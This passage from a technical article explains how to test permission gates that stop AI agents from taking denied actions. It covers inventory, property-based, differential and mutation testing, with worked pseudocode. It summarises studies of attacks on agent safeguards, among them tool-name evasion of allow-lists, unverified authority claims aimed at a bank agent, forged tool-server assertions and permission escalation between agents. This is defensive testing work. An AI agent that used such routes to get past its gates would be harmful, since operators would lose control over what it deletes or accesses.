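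Deleting code may also remove a check that another path relies on, so all the denial tests have to run again after a deletion. The new version then has to reach every machine. Confirming that the old function is gone from the source code isn't enough, because a missed server, like Knight's, can still run it.

### A test that lists every path

The wide test misses a new path until somebody adds it to the list. An inventory test removes this dependence on memory:

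```
inventory_test():
    found  = places_that_remove_files(whole_program)
           + registered_tools()
           + scheduled_jobs()
    listed = read_list("reviewed_paths")

    require found contains session, nightly_job and helper
    require found == listed

    for path in listed:
        if path.can_delete:
            result = run_test(path, protected_file)
            require result == "no violation observed"
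        else:
            require path.reason is not empty
```

If a developer adds a tool called `tidy_up`, the test fails because nobody has listed it. The developer must then write a denial test for the tool or explain why it can't delete anything. Joshi calls this kind of failure an "unlisted path" and recommends going through the program's register of tools, commands and settings, so that the test stays current as the code changes. The same approach can catch a new tool whose file argument has an unexpected name.

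The test needs to confirm that it found code paths to check. In *Bounded Loops* (2026), a study of checks in agent software, researchers replaced the code that registers tools with a version that did nothing, and three security tests still passed. One of them required that no tool accept a file path, which was trivially true when there were no tools. The pseudocode prevents this by requiring that the three known code paths be found.

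A greater weakness is that the inventory relies on people to describe each entry correctly. Joshi notes that such a test misses dangerous behaviour in a tool already declared. If the list describes `tidy_up` as harmless and it later starts deleting files through an outside program, the test will still pass. A search of the source code can also miss calls constructed at runtime. And if the test often fails for trivial reasons, developers will get used to adding entries without thinking, so changes to the list need the same independent review as changes to the tests.

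Listing the routes by which an assistant can cause effects outside its service takes some imagination. AWS's documentation for Amazon Quick is a useful model. It lists automated workflows, scheduled runs, tools on remote servers and code on the user's own computer. It also lists web searches because they send information out, though many people wouldn't think of them as actions. But the list is only documentation, so nothing fails automatically if a developer adds a route and forgets to mention it.

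A team can't write an inventory test for software whose code it can't inspect, such as a rented service. The nearest equivalent is to deny new capabilities until somebody has reviewed them. AWS's *Amazon Quick adds deny by default for custom permissions* (2026) announced such a setting in August. Previously, every new AI capability was available to all users on release, and administrators could restrict it only afterwards. With the setting, Quick denies selected users any new capability in a chosen category until an administrator allows it.

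The setting also blocks the existing capabilities in that category, so administrators have to go through them one by one, and users wait longer for new features. The setting applies only to permission profiles where someone has configured it. After a new release, an administrator can test it by sending a denied request directly to the server and then a permitted one, which must succeed.

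## How does adversarial testing find the failures nobody listed?

The tests described so far start from something already known, such as a missing file or a path on a list. Adversarial testing searches for inputs, orders of events or paths that break the guarantee. Developers can then keep whatever it finds as a permanent test.

### Starting from a fix

A security fix reveals a mistake that the developers may also have made elsewhere. A tester writes down the condition that the fix enforces, then looks for other places where it should hold. For `/scratch-archive`, the condition is that a file must be inside the permitted directory, not just in one whose name starts the same way.

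In the running example, this search might lead to the rule for `read_file`. If the agent is allowed to read only files in `/projects`, and the gate checks this with the same faulty comparison, the agent can also read files in `/projects-old`. Nobody would have reported this, because reading a file doesn't remove it.

The search takes little effort and could have found the third file that PraisonAI's developers missed, but it only finds mistakes similar to one already known. Searching for a faulty comparison of directory names won't reveal an approval that stays valid after Ana withdraws it. A text search can also miss the same mistake where the code is written differently.

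### Generating cases from the written requirement

A written policy often covers more than the code that first implemented it. Testers can find the gaps by writing test cases from the policy without looking at the code. ASSERT, an open-source tool that Microsoft released in June 2026, automates much of this work.

According to Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT*, a language model first expands the requirement into a list of permitted and forbidden behaviours, which developers can correct. Developers also choose which conditions to vary, such as the type of request or the available tools. ASSERT then generates single messages and longer conversations across these conditions, runs them against the agent and records its tool calls. Finally, a model judges each record against the list.

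In August, Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* demonstrated the method on a bank's customer support agent. The requirement was that the agent have verified authorisation before reading or changing any record with a sensitive risk level. The agent already had a deterministic, tested and correct gate for deposit accounts, but the services for loans, brokerage and client records were added later and never called it. Because the requirement wasn't limited to deposits, ASSERT generated test cases for all four kinds of record and exposed the gap.

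Microsoft compared three versions of the agent on the same 72 prompts and ran a separate stress test with 72 multi-turn scenarios. The agent violated the requirement in 8% of cases at baseline, in 6% with a stronger prompt, and in 0% with a shared rule for all services. None of the versions mishandled legitimate requests. It's unclear from the published chart which set the percentages describe, but both have 72 cases, so the stronger prompt prevented only about two violations, reducing them from about six to about four.

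The shared rule runs through the Agent Control Specification, which Microsoft describes as an open specification for governing agents while they run. The rule checks a record's risk level but not its type. It treats a record with no risk level as standard, so it would miss a future service that omits this field, much as the gate missed the loan service. The part of the rule that Microsoft published checks a read after the tool has returned its result, which may be early enough to withhold the data but would be too late to stop a deletion.

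In the second behaviour, customers pressed the agent by claiming an authority that nobody had verified. No field in the request distinguished them from legitimate customers, so a fixed rule couldn't separate the two groups. On 120 new cases, a stronger prompt and a classifier each reduced observed violations to 0%. However, the agent mishandled 47% of legitimate work with the prompt, compared with 27% both with the classifier and before either change. The two fixes would have scored the same on a test that counted only violations.

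Microsoft ran these synthetic cases on its own demonstration agent and says they don't show how common such failures are in real use. It also says nobody had to anticipate the conversations that exposed the first gap. But ASSERT varies the conditions that developers declare, so it may miss loans if neither the requirement nor the developers point to them. In its validation, Microsoft found that the description of the behaviour largely determines what the cases cover.

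The judge is another source of error. Its verdicts typically matched those of human reviewers 80% to 90% of the time, while the reviewers agreed with each other about 90% of the time.

Generated conversations can also supply tool calls for testing the gate itself. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026), a study of safety tests for agents' tool calls, uses a language model to turn abstract failure patterns into realistic user instructions, some of which imply that someone has already done the necessary verification. The agent's model may refuse these instructions, so developers can collect the forbidden tool calls from runs where it attempted them and submit those calls directly to the gate.

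### Attacking one condition at a time

A check often combines several conditions, and a tester can break them one at a time in an otherwise valid request. Luo and colleagues tested the repaired programs in *SecProbe* this way.

Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, used this method on an extension to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to call tools on other servers. MCP doesn't specify which servers an agent should trust. With Metere's extension, a server can publish an assertion, a short signed document that gives its identity and the sensitivity of the data it may handle. The agent software verifies the assertion before using the server, then allows only the tools the operator has listed for that server.

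A language model wrote the attacks, including 31 attempts to evade the tool list with names that resembled permitted ones or contained extra text. The software denied all 31 and allowed only the two names that matched the list exactly. A counter in the simulated network confirmed that no denied call went out.

The suite also contained two valid and twelve invalid assertions. The invalid ones included assertions with no signature, with an expired signing key, and with a change made after signing. The software accepted both valid assertions and rejected all twelve invalid ones. Each invalid assertion differed from a valid one in only one way, so the tests could also check that this difference had caused the rejection.

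The attacks exposed a weakness in an earlier verifier. An assertion can list the servers for which it is valid, but the verifier didn't enforce this list, so it could accept a genuine assertion from the wrong server. Metere added the check, and the suite now includes this case. An assertion without a list is still valid from any server, so other protections have to prevent its misuse.

This method works well for conditions the check is supposed to enforce, but it can miss one that nobody thought to include. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) reports such an omission. Agent2Agent is a protocol for messages between agents. The paper simulates a medical insurance claim that passes from a client to a patient's agent, then to a hospital's agent and then to an insurer's agent.

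They tested 15 adversarial conditions, such as a changed amount, an unauthorised participant or a reused request. The software rejected 14 as intended. In the remaining test, they examined the delegation-path check on its own. They added permission to approve a reimbursement to what the patient's agent had delegated to the hospital's agent, and the check accepted it. It compared the participants, their order and the final destination with the expected ones, but it didn't compare the permissions. If Scopeᵢ is the set of permissions at step i, the missing condition was:

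Scopeᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Scopeᵢ

Donno and colleagues emphasise that this did not bypass the complete system, because an attacker would also need the key that protects the authorisation record. The components that create or verify the record share this key. When they separately investigated an attack with the key, a malicious hospital agent raised the claim's limit from 120 to 9,000 euros, and the claim passed every check.

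The researchers also repeated five of the attacks 100 times each, and the software rejected all 500 attempts. They don't interpret this as a detection rate, because the checks were deterministic and the attacks stayed the same. Generating many different sets of permissions would have been a more useful test of the missing condition.

### Random sequences and shrinking

Property-based testing generates such variety automatically. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, define it as an approximate check of the statement:

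∀x ∈ X: pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x))

Here X is the set of possible inputs, pre(x) means that x is valid, f(x) is the program's output, and P is the property that must hold. A generator draws inputs from X, and an oracle checks P for each one. If P fails, the testing library looks for a smaller input that still fails, which is called shrinking.

*Teralizer* (2025), a study of turning ordinary tests into property-based ones, gives an example. An absolute-value function should leave zero and positive numbers unchanged, but a faulty version handles zero correctly and returns positive numbers as negative. A test that uses only zero passes, while generated positive numbers reveal the fault.

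For an agent, the input can be a sequence of actions. Suppose the running example has two protected files, A and B, and a file C in `/scratch`. For simplicity, Ana's approval covers a file until she withdraws it. The generator chooses each step from 14 options: approve A or B, withdraw either approval, start the helper, or delete any of the three files through any of the three paths.

```
replay(steps):
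    start a fresh copy of the agent software
    create A and B in /protected, and C in /scratch
    approved = {}                        # the test's own record

    for step in steps:
        approve f:      approve(f);  add f to approved
        withdraw f:     withdraw(f); remove f from approved
        start helper:   start_helper()
        delete f by p:  if p is not running: skip this step
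                        permitted = (f == C) or (f in approved)
                        p.submit("delete_file", f)
                        p.wait_until_idle()
                        if gone(f) and not permitted:
                            return "violation"
                        if not gone(f) and permitted:
                            return "wrong denial"
                        if gone(f): create f again

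    return "no violation observed"
```

The test keeps its own record of approvals because the gate's record might be wrong. The permitted deletions in each sequence are positive controls.

Now suppose the helper copies the list of approvals when it starts and never checks the original again. Nobody has noticed this mistake. After some successful runs, the generator produces this sequence:

```
 1  delete C by session
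 2  approve B
 3  approve A
 4  delete B by nightly job
 5  start helper
 6  delete C by helper
 7  withdraw B
 8  withdraw A
 9  delete A by session        refused, as it should be
10  approve B
11  delete A by helper         A is gone: violation
```

The shrinker removes some of the steps and replays the rest on a fresh copy. Without steps 1 to 5, the helper never starts, so there is no violation and the shrinker restores them. Without steps 6 to 10, A still has its approval, so the deletion is permitted. Smaller cuts are more successful. The violation remains after the shrinker removes steps 1 and 2, then step 4, then steps 6 and 7, and finally steps 9 and 10:

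```
approve A
start helper
withdraw A
delete A by helper             A is gone: violation
```

Removing any of these four steps makes the violation disappear, so the developers know where to look. The shrinker must accept a shorter sequence only if it produces the same kind of failure. The same mistake can also make the helper refuse a deletion that Ana approved after the helper started, and a shrinker that accepted any failure could end up with that less serious one instead.

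The developers store the four steps as a regression test, along with a positive control that omits the withdrawal and requires A to disappear. They should save the steps themselves, not just the random seed (the number from which the generator produced them), because a later change to the generator may make the same seed produce a different sequence.

Long sequences are useful here even though the final example is short. With 14 possible steps, there are 38,416 sequences of four steps, and only two cause this violation, one for A and one for B. A sequence of 20 steps contains 4,845 ways to pick four steps in order, so each run has many more chances to include one of those two.

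The generator can't find failures that require a step it doesn't include. This one never restarts the software or changes a link, so it would miss an approval that comes back after a restart. *Etna* (2026), a platform for comparing generators, evaluates them by planting known faults in a program and counting how many the tests detect. It uses this count rather than the amount of code run because running more code doesn't always reveal more bugs.

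Some failures are also hard to observe. In Naziri and colleagues' study, a test of the job scheduler cronie had to exceed one of the program's limits to reveal how cronie had interpreted a line of its configuration. A test of an agent that sends email needs a dummy mail server that records each message.

### How much property tests find

Naziri and colleagues had AI models write property-based tests for ten large programs, including databases, compilers and cronie. They filed 180 bug reports, of which 44 duplicated reports by other people. Maintainers have confirmed 65 of the other 136 and rejected three, and the rest await an answer. Most of the bugs produced wrong results without a crash, so checking only for crashes would have missed them.

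*Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) reports less encouraging results from comparing property tests with existing hand-written tests on 366 planted faults in four modules. The property tests caught only three faults that the hand-written tests missed. The property tests were far more efficient per test, but a team with a large suite may gain little from them if it mainly wants to catch small coding errors. The helper's stale list is a different kind of failure because it appears only after several steps in a certain order.

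*Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a survey, reports that many properties written by AI models in an earlier study by Vikram and colleagues were wrong or trivial. A trivial property might check only that a function returns the right type of value. The equivalent for a gate would be "the answer is always allow or deny", which remains true even if the gate allows everything.

A wrong property causes false alarms. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025), a coding agent wrote tests for 933 Python modules and reported 984 likely bugs. The researchers reviewed 50 reports from the 80% that a model had ranked highest and judged 28 to be real. So someone has to examine each failure before it becomes a permanent test. This is easier than usual for the guarantee about denied actions, because the property is already written down and the missing file is easy to confirm.

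### Comparing two programs

Differential testing gives the same input to two programs that should agree and examines every difference. It is useful when nobody has worked out the right answer for each input in advance. In Naziri and colleagues' study, 41% of the test oracles compared a result with another run or another implementation.

Developers can test a gate by comparing it with its previous version. Joshi's stored table of decisions is one form of this comparison, and developers can extend it by submitting recorded and generated calls to both versions through each path. If the new version was supposed to permit deletions in `/tmp`, every newly permitted call should be a deletion there.

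A defect that exists in both versions produces no difference. A separate implementation might reveal the defect, but only if it doesn't share the same assumptions. *BACGUARD* (Ndebugre, 2026) describes a guard that sits in front of a web application and blocks requests for data that a user isn't allowed to see. Ndebugre gave the same facts about users and ownership to Open Policy Agent, a standard policy engine, which blocked the same attacks as the guard's fixed rules and had the same false alarm rate. But both missed the same leak, in which the application's response contained another user's data, because they examined only the request.

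Comparing the gate with the code that carries out the action is often more productive. Both have to determine which file or record a request refers to. If their results differ, the gate may approve one action while the code performs another.

In 22 attempts, Ndebugre found two failures of this kind. The guard didn't convert equivalent forms of an address to a single form before looking up the rule, and it didn't reject requests that repeated a parameter. Ndebugre fixed both and then tried 180 variants of known attacks across six applications, none of which got past the guard.

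These variants rely on a metamorphic oracle, which checks whether the results for two inputs that differ in a known way are related as expected. If a rewritten request means the same as the original, the gate should return the same verdict. In the running example, a tester could generate different names for the same file and compare the file the gate checked with the one that disappears from a disposable disk.

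### Blind spots that the gate and its tests share

Metere built the MCP extension and set up its tests, and Ndebugre built the web guard and attacked it. A person who overlooks a case when writing a gate can easily overlook it again when writing the tests. Using a language model adds variety to the attacks, but the model may attack only the parts the author describes to it. If the same model wrote the gate, its attacks may also rest on the same mistaken assumptions.

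Adding more cases from the same source does little to solve this problem. Metere also had the model Llama 3.2 generate 27,025 different tool names and 14,378 different forged assertions, and the software rejected them all. Metere argues that a stronger model would have made no difference, because the gate requires names to match exactly and the model had no key to sign assertions.

This is a good argument for the gate's design, but it also shows how little the campaign could discover. The verifier checks the signature before it checks which server sent the assertion. A forgery without a valid signature never reaches the second check, so the campaign couldn't have found the weakness in the earlier verifier. Finding it required a genuine assertion from the wrong server, which the much smaller corpus included. Neither set of attacks covers a permitted tool that changes its behaviour after the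 software has admitted its server. Metere leaves that problem to a separate monitor.

Real use can supply cases that a test's author didn't imagine. When Ndebugre operated an application with an automated browser, the browser reached parts of the server that the synthetic tests didn't cover. Microsoft added seven categories to its list of ways agents fail, based on 12 months of red-team work in which specialists attacked deployed systems.

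Using different testing methods also helps. On two compilers, Naziri and colleagues compared the model-written property tests with two specialised fuzzers, which generate unusual inputs and check for crashes. The fuzzers found 23 and 4 crashes and the property tests found 4, with none in common.

An outside auditor can search for failures with different assumptions from the developers'. The developers give the auditor the written guarantee, a copy of the software and a disposable machine. They withhold their own tests at first, because an auditor who reads them first may mistake the developers' assumptions about what can go wrong for facts about the system. The auditor makes a separate list of effects and paths, decides how to observe each effect, and looks for violations. The two sides then compare lists.

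The overlap between the developers' list of defects and the auditor's gives a rough estimate of how many defects neither has found. Suppose the developers know of ten defects and the auditor independently finds six, three of which are also on the developers' list. The auditor found 30% of the known defects. If the auditor also found 30% of all the defects, there are about 20 in total. The two lists together contain 13, so about seven are still unfound. The estimate is very uncertain with numbers this small, and it is too low because both sides find the same obvious defects and miss the same obscure ones.

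Auditors have limited time and may know the software less well than its developers do. As with the Air Force's tiger teams, an audit that finds nothing doesn't show that the system is secure. An audit also covers only the version the auditor examined, so the developers need to turn each finding into a regression test. RAMPART, which Microsoft (2026) released, is one framework for doing this.

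## How do we know that the tests would fail if the gate did?

A test suite may pass because the gate blocked every denied call, or because the tests can't detect one that gets through. Developers can find out which by breaking the gate on purpose and confirming that a test fails. But first they need to know that the tests checked anything at all.

### Passing without examining anything

A vacuous pass occurs when a check succeeds without examining what it was supposed to examine. Hill (2026), in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, uses the term for any acceptance where an intended comparison was missing, skipped, or run on nothing.

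The idea comes from model checking, in which a program checks whether a stated property holds in the possible runs of a model of a system. Suppose the property is "every request eventually gets a reply". If the model never produces a request, the property holds, so the program reports success even if the part that sends replies doesn't work.

Hill credits Beer and colleagues, who worked on hardware verification at IBM, with introducing automatic detection of such results. They reported that when engineers first checked a new design, about a fifth of the formulas usually held only for such empty reasons, and that the cause every time was a genuine fault, whether in the design, in its specification or in its environment. Ben-David and Kupferman, however, write in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* that many such results are highly informative but that users consider others meaningless.

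To detect a vacuous result, Beer and colleagues replace part of the formula and check whether the answer can change. For a test suite, the guarantee about denied actions reads:

arrives(a) ∧ denied(a) → ¬effect(a)

Now replace the right-hand side with a statement that is always false:

arrives(a) ∧ denied(a) → false

If this second formula also holds in every test run, then no denied call ever reached the gate. The first formula held only because there were no such calls, so the passing tests provide no evidence about whether the gate works.

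### A release gate that passed without running all its checks

A suite can also pass vacuously because some of its tests never ran. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes a production system where this happened. Its release gate, a check that had to pass before a new version could go out, tested a set of detectors that search stored sensor readings for certain conditions. Nobody had set up one of the databases in the test environment, so every case that needed it raised an error. The software recorded those cases as "unavailable", and the gate still reported PASS.

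Two of the cases were meant to confirm that a detector raises no alert when nothing is wrong, but neither ran. In another group, which checked for consistency, only six of the eight cases ran. Builds passed for about two weeks while these cases were not running. The only visible sign was the short running time, which looked like good performance.

Two rules decided the result:

```
results = the cases that produced a result

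rule 1:  pass if results contains no violations

rule 2:  consistent = "no answer" if results is empty,
                      otherwise true or false
         pass if consistent is not false
```

If nothing runs, the first rule counts zero violations and passes. The second rule also passes, because "no answer" isn't the same as false. Before applying either rule, the software dropped the cases that failed to run, and nothing compared the number of remaining cases with the expected number. No single step was obviously wrong, and recording a case as unavailable when it couldn't run, for instance, was accurate.

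The repair added a third result, "unable to determine", which blocks the release. It applies to the whole suite, as the verdict "inconclusive" applies to a single test. The release gate now compares the number of cases that ran with the number that should have run according to the case definitions. The second rule passes only if the answer is true. The next build failed with the same six out of eight that had previously passed. Six of the eleven regression tests for the new rules failed on the old code.

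Jeon makes a related point about logs. If a gate's log shows no refusals under a rule, then either no call broke the rule, no call could break it, or the gate never evaluated it. The lack of refusals is evidence that the agent behaved well only if somebody has ruled out the last two explanations.

The account comes from one author, who removed all identifying details, so outsiders can't inspect the system. But any reader can check the flaw in the two rules by logic alone.

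The repair is also limited for denial tests because it shows only that every case ran, not that each case could detect a fault. Separate work found that one of the detectors was firing by a margin of only 0.000177 percentage points. If it had stopped firing, the repaired release gate would still have passed.

### Breaking the policy on purpose

Mutation testing checks whether tests can detect faults. A tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small fault, and runs the tests on every copy. A mutant is "killed" if any test fails and survives if they all pass. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed. Some changes don't affect what the program does, so no test can detect them, and testers try to leave these equivalent mutants out of the score.

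Martin and Xie, in *A Fault Model and Mutation Testing of Access Control Policies*, applied the method to policies in 2007. They used XACML, a standard language for stating who may do what. Their example policy has two rules for a document called `demo:5`, and the first rule that applies decides:

1. Deny dissemination of the document to three named users, one of whom is `testuser1`.
2. Permit everything else.

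One kind of fault reverses a rule's decision, which gives two mutants. In the first, rule 1 permits dissemination to the named users. A request from `testuser1` kills this mutant, because the original policy denies the request and the mutant permits it. In the second, rule 2 denies everything else. The request from `testuser1` doesn't kill this mutant, because rule 1 decides the request before rule 2 applies. Only a request from someone who isn't a named user can kill it.

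Martin and Xie looked for equivalent mutants with a tool that searches for a request on which two versions of a policy give different results. The tool can find only some equivalent mutants. The faults in their study also include typing errors, such as `demo5` for `demo:5`, which would leave the real document without its rule.

They count a mutant as killed if its answer to a request differs from the original's. This measures whether the requests are varied enough, but a real test must also contain an assertion that fails when the answer differs. Only tests with fixed expected answers can kill a mutant of the policy. The policy-reading tests described earlier would miss these faults because they take the expected answer from the policy. If a mutant permits deletions in `/home`, the expected answer changes from deny to allow, and the test still passes.

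### Deleting one refusal at a time

For the gate itself, it is more useful to mutate only the refusal sites, which are the statements in a checker's code that each reject one kind of bad input. The tool deletes one refusal site, runs all the tests, restores the site and moves on to the next. If no test fails after a deletion, the developers could lose that refusal without noticing.

Suppose the policy in the running example has gained two rules. The agent may not delete whole directories, and callers that aren't registered may not delete anything. The gate then has three refusal sites:

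```
check(call):
    reasons = []
    if call.file is outside "/scratch":  add "location" to reasons    # site 1
    if call.file is a directory:         add "directory" to reasons   # site 2
    if call.caller is not registered:    add "caller" to reasons      # site 3
    return "allow" if reasons is empty, otherwise "deny"
```

The developers have written three tests:

- In test A, a registered caller tries to delete a file in `/protected`, which must remain.
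- In test B, an unregistered caller tries to delete a file in `/protected`, which must remain.
- In test C, a registered caller deletes a file in `/scratch`, which must disappear.

| Deleted site | Test A | Test B | Test C | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Passes | Passes | Passes | The suite is ready to use |
| 1 (location) | Fails | Passes | Passes | Caught |
| 2 (directory) | Passes | Passes | Passes | Survives |
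| 3 (caller) | Passes | Passes | Passes | Survives |

The score is one out of three. The tests still pass when site 2 is deleted because no test tries to delete a directory. They also pass when site 3 is deleted, even though test B was written for it, because the file in test B is also outside `/scratch` and site 1 still refuses the call. A coverage tool, which records the lines that run during a test, would show site 3 as covered.

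To catch all three deletions, the developers move the file in test B to `/scratch`, so that only the caller is wrong. They also add a test in which a registered caller tries to delete a directory in `/scratch`.

Developers should also delete each call to the gate, one path at a time. If they remove the call from the nightly job, for example, only a test that sends a denied action through that job can fail. Deleting refusals inside the gate won't show whether that test exists.

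### What Hill measured

Hill used this method in August 2026 on a program he had written to check "evidence bundles", which are sets of files that support published claims about AI agents. Each bundle states headline figures and lists its files, each with a hash, a code that changes if the file's content changes. The program recomputes the figures from the files and refuses the bundle if anything doesn't match. It doesn't control agents' actions, but like a gate it contains many separate refusals, and a mistake in any of them can let something false through.

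The study began with an outside audit by an engineer, Giulio D'Erme. He submitted a bundle that claimed 9,999 verdicts, although the original evidence contained three. The program recomputed the figure from an empty evidence file, found no mismatch and accepted the bundle. Hill adopted D'Erme's fix, then searched by hand and found four more checks that were missing or that the program could skip.

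He then deleted the program's 112 refusal sites one at a time. He counted a deletion as caught if a unit test failed, if the program stopped accepting a valid bundle, or if it stopped refusing one of 16 tampered bundles stored as test inputs. The tests caught 37 deletions and missed the other 75, two thirds of the total.

| Version of the program | Refusal sites scored | Deletions caught | Score | Unit tests |
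|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the fix from the audit | 112 | 37 | 33.0% | 114 |
| After four more fixes, each with a fixture | 119 | 39 | 32.8% | 114 |
| After one test for each untested refusal | 119 | 112 | 94.1% | 189 |
| Final version in the study | 143 | 143 | 100% | 258 |

The second row shows the results after Hill fixed his four defects and stored a fixture for each, following the usual practice of turning each known bug into a test. The fixtures protected against regressions in those four fixes. But the fixes added seven refusal sites, and the tests caught the deletion of only two of them. Of the original 112 deletions, the tests still caught 37.

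Hill then wrote 75 new tests, one for each refusal whose deletion had survived the first measurement, and the score rose to 112 out of 119. This approach added 36 times as many catches as fixing bugs had, but that ratio doesn't measure their relative effectiveness. Hill acknowledges that the 75 tests took far more work than the four fixtures, and that each test targeted exactly what the score measures. He couldn't know in advance whether a bundle could trigger each refusal, but nearly all of them turned out to be reachable. The final version has 146 sites, and he left three out of the score because no bundle could trigger them.

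The score also fell several times as the program grew. When a new type of bundle added twelve refusals, the score dropped from 100% to 97.2%, although the tests still caught every deletion they had caught before. Hill now repeats the measurement in continuous integration, which blocks a change if the score is below 99%. An earlier check with a lower threshold had already blocked a change in which he added a comparison without a test. The full measurement takes less than six minutes, so it is practical to run on every change to a program of this size.

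Hill wrote the program, the tests, the deletion tool and the list of exclusions, and every bundle in the public registry comes from his projects. D'Erme's audit is the only part of the study that comes from outside. Hill says so prominently and doesn't claim that the figures apply to other software. The code is public, so others can repeat the measurement.

### Why 16 fixtures can catch at most 16 deletions

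Hill kept the 16 tampered bundles to show that the program could refuse. Without the unit tests, the bundles caught only 10 of the 112 deletions. Better fixtures would have helped a little, but 16 of them could have caught at most 16 deletions.

To see why, let Sᵢ be the set of refusal sites that object to fixture i. The program refuses the fixture as long as at least one site objects. If a tool deletes site s, the program accepts the fixture only if s was the sole site that objected, which means Sᵢ = {s}. So the deletions that n fixtures can catch are:

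Caught = { s : Sᵢ = {s} for some i from 1 to n }

Each fixture adds at most one site to this set, so with n fixtures and m refusal sites, the score can't exceed n/m. Here the limit is 16/112, or about 14%. The actual score was 10/112, or about 9%. Each of the six fixtures that caught nothing must have triggered either several refusals at once or a rejection in code outside the 112 sites.

The same limit applies to a test that checks only whether a file is still on the disk. The wide test described earlier makes over 600 attempts to delete files outside `/scratch`. If those calls break only the location rule, together they can detect the removal of only one refusal site. A gate with 50 refusal sites needs at least 50 calls that are denied for different reasons.

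A test can get around the limit by checking the complete list of reasons for a refusal. In the worked example, the original test B would expect exactly "location" and "caller". If site 3 disappeared, the list would contain only "location" and the test would fail. But the file would still be safe, so the failure wouldn't show that site 3 can stop a call by itself.

Each of Hill's 75 tests requires an exact list of reasons for the refusal. In most cases, the program accepts the tampered bundle once the tool deletes the refusal being tested, so that refusal was the only protection. Hill had to rewrite several tests after discovering that an outdated hash, rather than the faulty figure he meant to test, had caused the refusal.

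### What deletion can't reveal

Before the measurement, Hill had found four defects by hand, which makes it possible to check whether the surviving deletions would have led him to them:

| What the program failed to check | Related refusal whose deletion survived |
|---|---|
| Headline figures stored as text | The refusal of incorrect headline figures |
| Severity labels it didn't recognise, which counted as zero | The refusal of incorrect totals |
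| Identifiers missing from the evidence | The refusal of incorrect identifiers |
| Evidence files that no check ever read | None |

In the first three cases, the program had a suitable refusal but could skip it or run it on the wrong data, and the tests would still have passed if that refusal had been removed. In the fourth, nobody had written a refusal. A tool that deletes statements can't detect a missing refusal because there is nothing to delete.

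D'Erme later gave another example, reporting that the program accepted a bundle in which one evidence file was only a link to a file elsewhere on the computer. Hill confirmed this on the version that had scored 143 out of 143. The score was correct because the tests covered every refusal in the program, but none of those refusals dealt with links.

Deleting a refusal also leaves the condition in front of it unchanged. Suppose site 1 in the worked example still has the faulty comparison that treats `/scratch-archive` as part of `/scratch`. Test A fails when the tool deletes the site, so the gate can score three out of three while the agent deletes files in `/scratch-archive`. Other kinds of mutation change comparisons and limits, and Hill plans to try some of them. Even these don't represent every real fault. Hill cites a study by Just and colleagues in which 17% of 357 real faults from five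 programs didn't correspond to any of the usual mutants.

A high deletion score shows that the tests can detect the removal of refusals already in the gate. Developers still need the written policy, adversarial testing or an outside auditor to find missing refusals.

### Safeguards for the test apparatus

The tools that test the tests can also pass vacuously. Hill's first measurement after his four fixes gave a score of 119 out of 119, but the true score was 39. One of the fixes had correctly made two existing tests fail, because they used real bundles that broke the new rule. The deletion tool counted any failure in the suite as a catch, so those two failures made it count every deletion as caught.

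The remedy is a green baseline, meaning that every test must pass on the unchanged program before the first deletion. PIT, a widely used mutation tool for Java, already insists on this. The following procedure for the example gate begins the same way:

```
test_the_tests():
    require every expected test runs and passes on the real gate

    sites = find_refusal_sites(gate)
    require size(sites) == 3

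    for site in sites:
        require some test reports a violation or a wrong reason
                on a copy of the gate without site

    for test in denial_tests:
        require test reports a violation
                on a copy of the gate that allows everything
```

The second requirement pins the number of refusal sites. Hill showed why by moving four refusals into one shared function, which didn't change the program's behavior but left the tool with three fewer sites to find. Deleting the shared statement disabled all four refusals at once, so a test for any one of them would catch the deletion. The score could therefore stay high while the tests covered less. With a pinned count, the tool stops and reports the difference.

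Jeon recommends calculating the expected number of cases from their definitions, because a fixed number goes out of date when somebody adds a case. That is a problem if the check only sets a minimum. If it requires the exact number, as Hill's does, adding a case also stops the run, and somebody has to update the number. A number calculated from the definitions falls when somebody deletes one, so the check misses the deletion. For a small set of safety tests, a fixed number is safer, provided that a second person approves each change to it.

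Exact assertions catch refusals that happen for the wrong reason. On Windows, a common setting of the version-control program Git changes the line endings in text files, which alters their hashes. When Hill's program ran on such a copy, it still refused all 20 of the tampered bundles he had by then, but it refused 14 of them only because the hashes had changed. A script that checked only for refusals reported success. The valid bundle, which serves as a positive control, revealed the problem because the program refused it too. Comparing the reasons would also have shown which tests no longer tested what they were meant to.

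The last loop in the procedure uses a gate that allows everything, so every denial test must report a violation. If one still passes, either something other than the gate is protecting the file, such as the operating system's permissions, or the test never submitted its call.

The code that adds up the results needs a similar test. Jeon advises giving it an input in which every case fails to run, and requiring it to block the release. Both of the faulty rules in the release gate would have failed this test. So would one of Hill's early scripts, which counted every error as a refusal and so reported that the program had refused all 16 tampered bundles when the program hadn't started.

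Developers can also keep a broken version permanently. Singavarapu and Bhatt (2026), in *A Trust Ledger and an Execution Check for CPG-Based C-to-Lean 4 Autoformalization*, describe a program that translates C code into Lean. One error made a translated loop return 0 for every input, but the program's coverage figures were the same before and after the repair. They therefore keep the faulty translation in the test suite next to the correct one, and the tests must continue to distinguish the two. For the example gate, developers would keep a copy with the old `/scratch-archive` comparison, and the narrow test would always have to fail on that copy.

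These safeguards have to run automatically, because knowing about the problem offers little protection. Hill lists seven occasions during his study when his own tools reported success without measuring anything. Jeon lists eleven similar errors from work on *Silent Success*. In one, a checker read no files and reported no violations. In another, a check meant to run before every saved change had never run in Jeon's copy of the project because a setting was missing, although the file containing the check had always been there.

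## How much does a passing suite prove?

Suppose every denial test for the running example passes, and the developers have confirmed that each test can fail. How much they can rely on this result depends on whether the tests sent scripted calls to the gate or let a real model choose the calls.

### Scripted calls and live models

A deterministic gate returns the same decision whenever it receives the same call with the same policy and stored data. If it blocks a scripted deletion in `/protected` once, repeating the test a thousand times on the same version adds almost no evidence, unless timing matters. The developers learn more only by changing the file, the caller, the path or the order of events.

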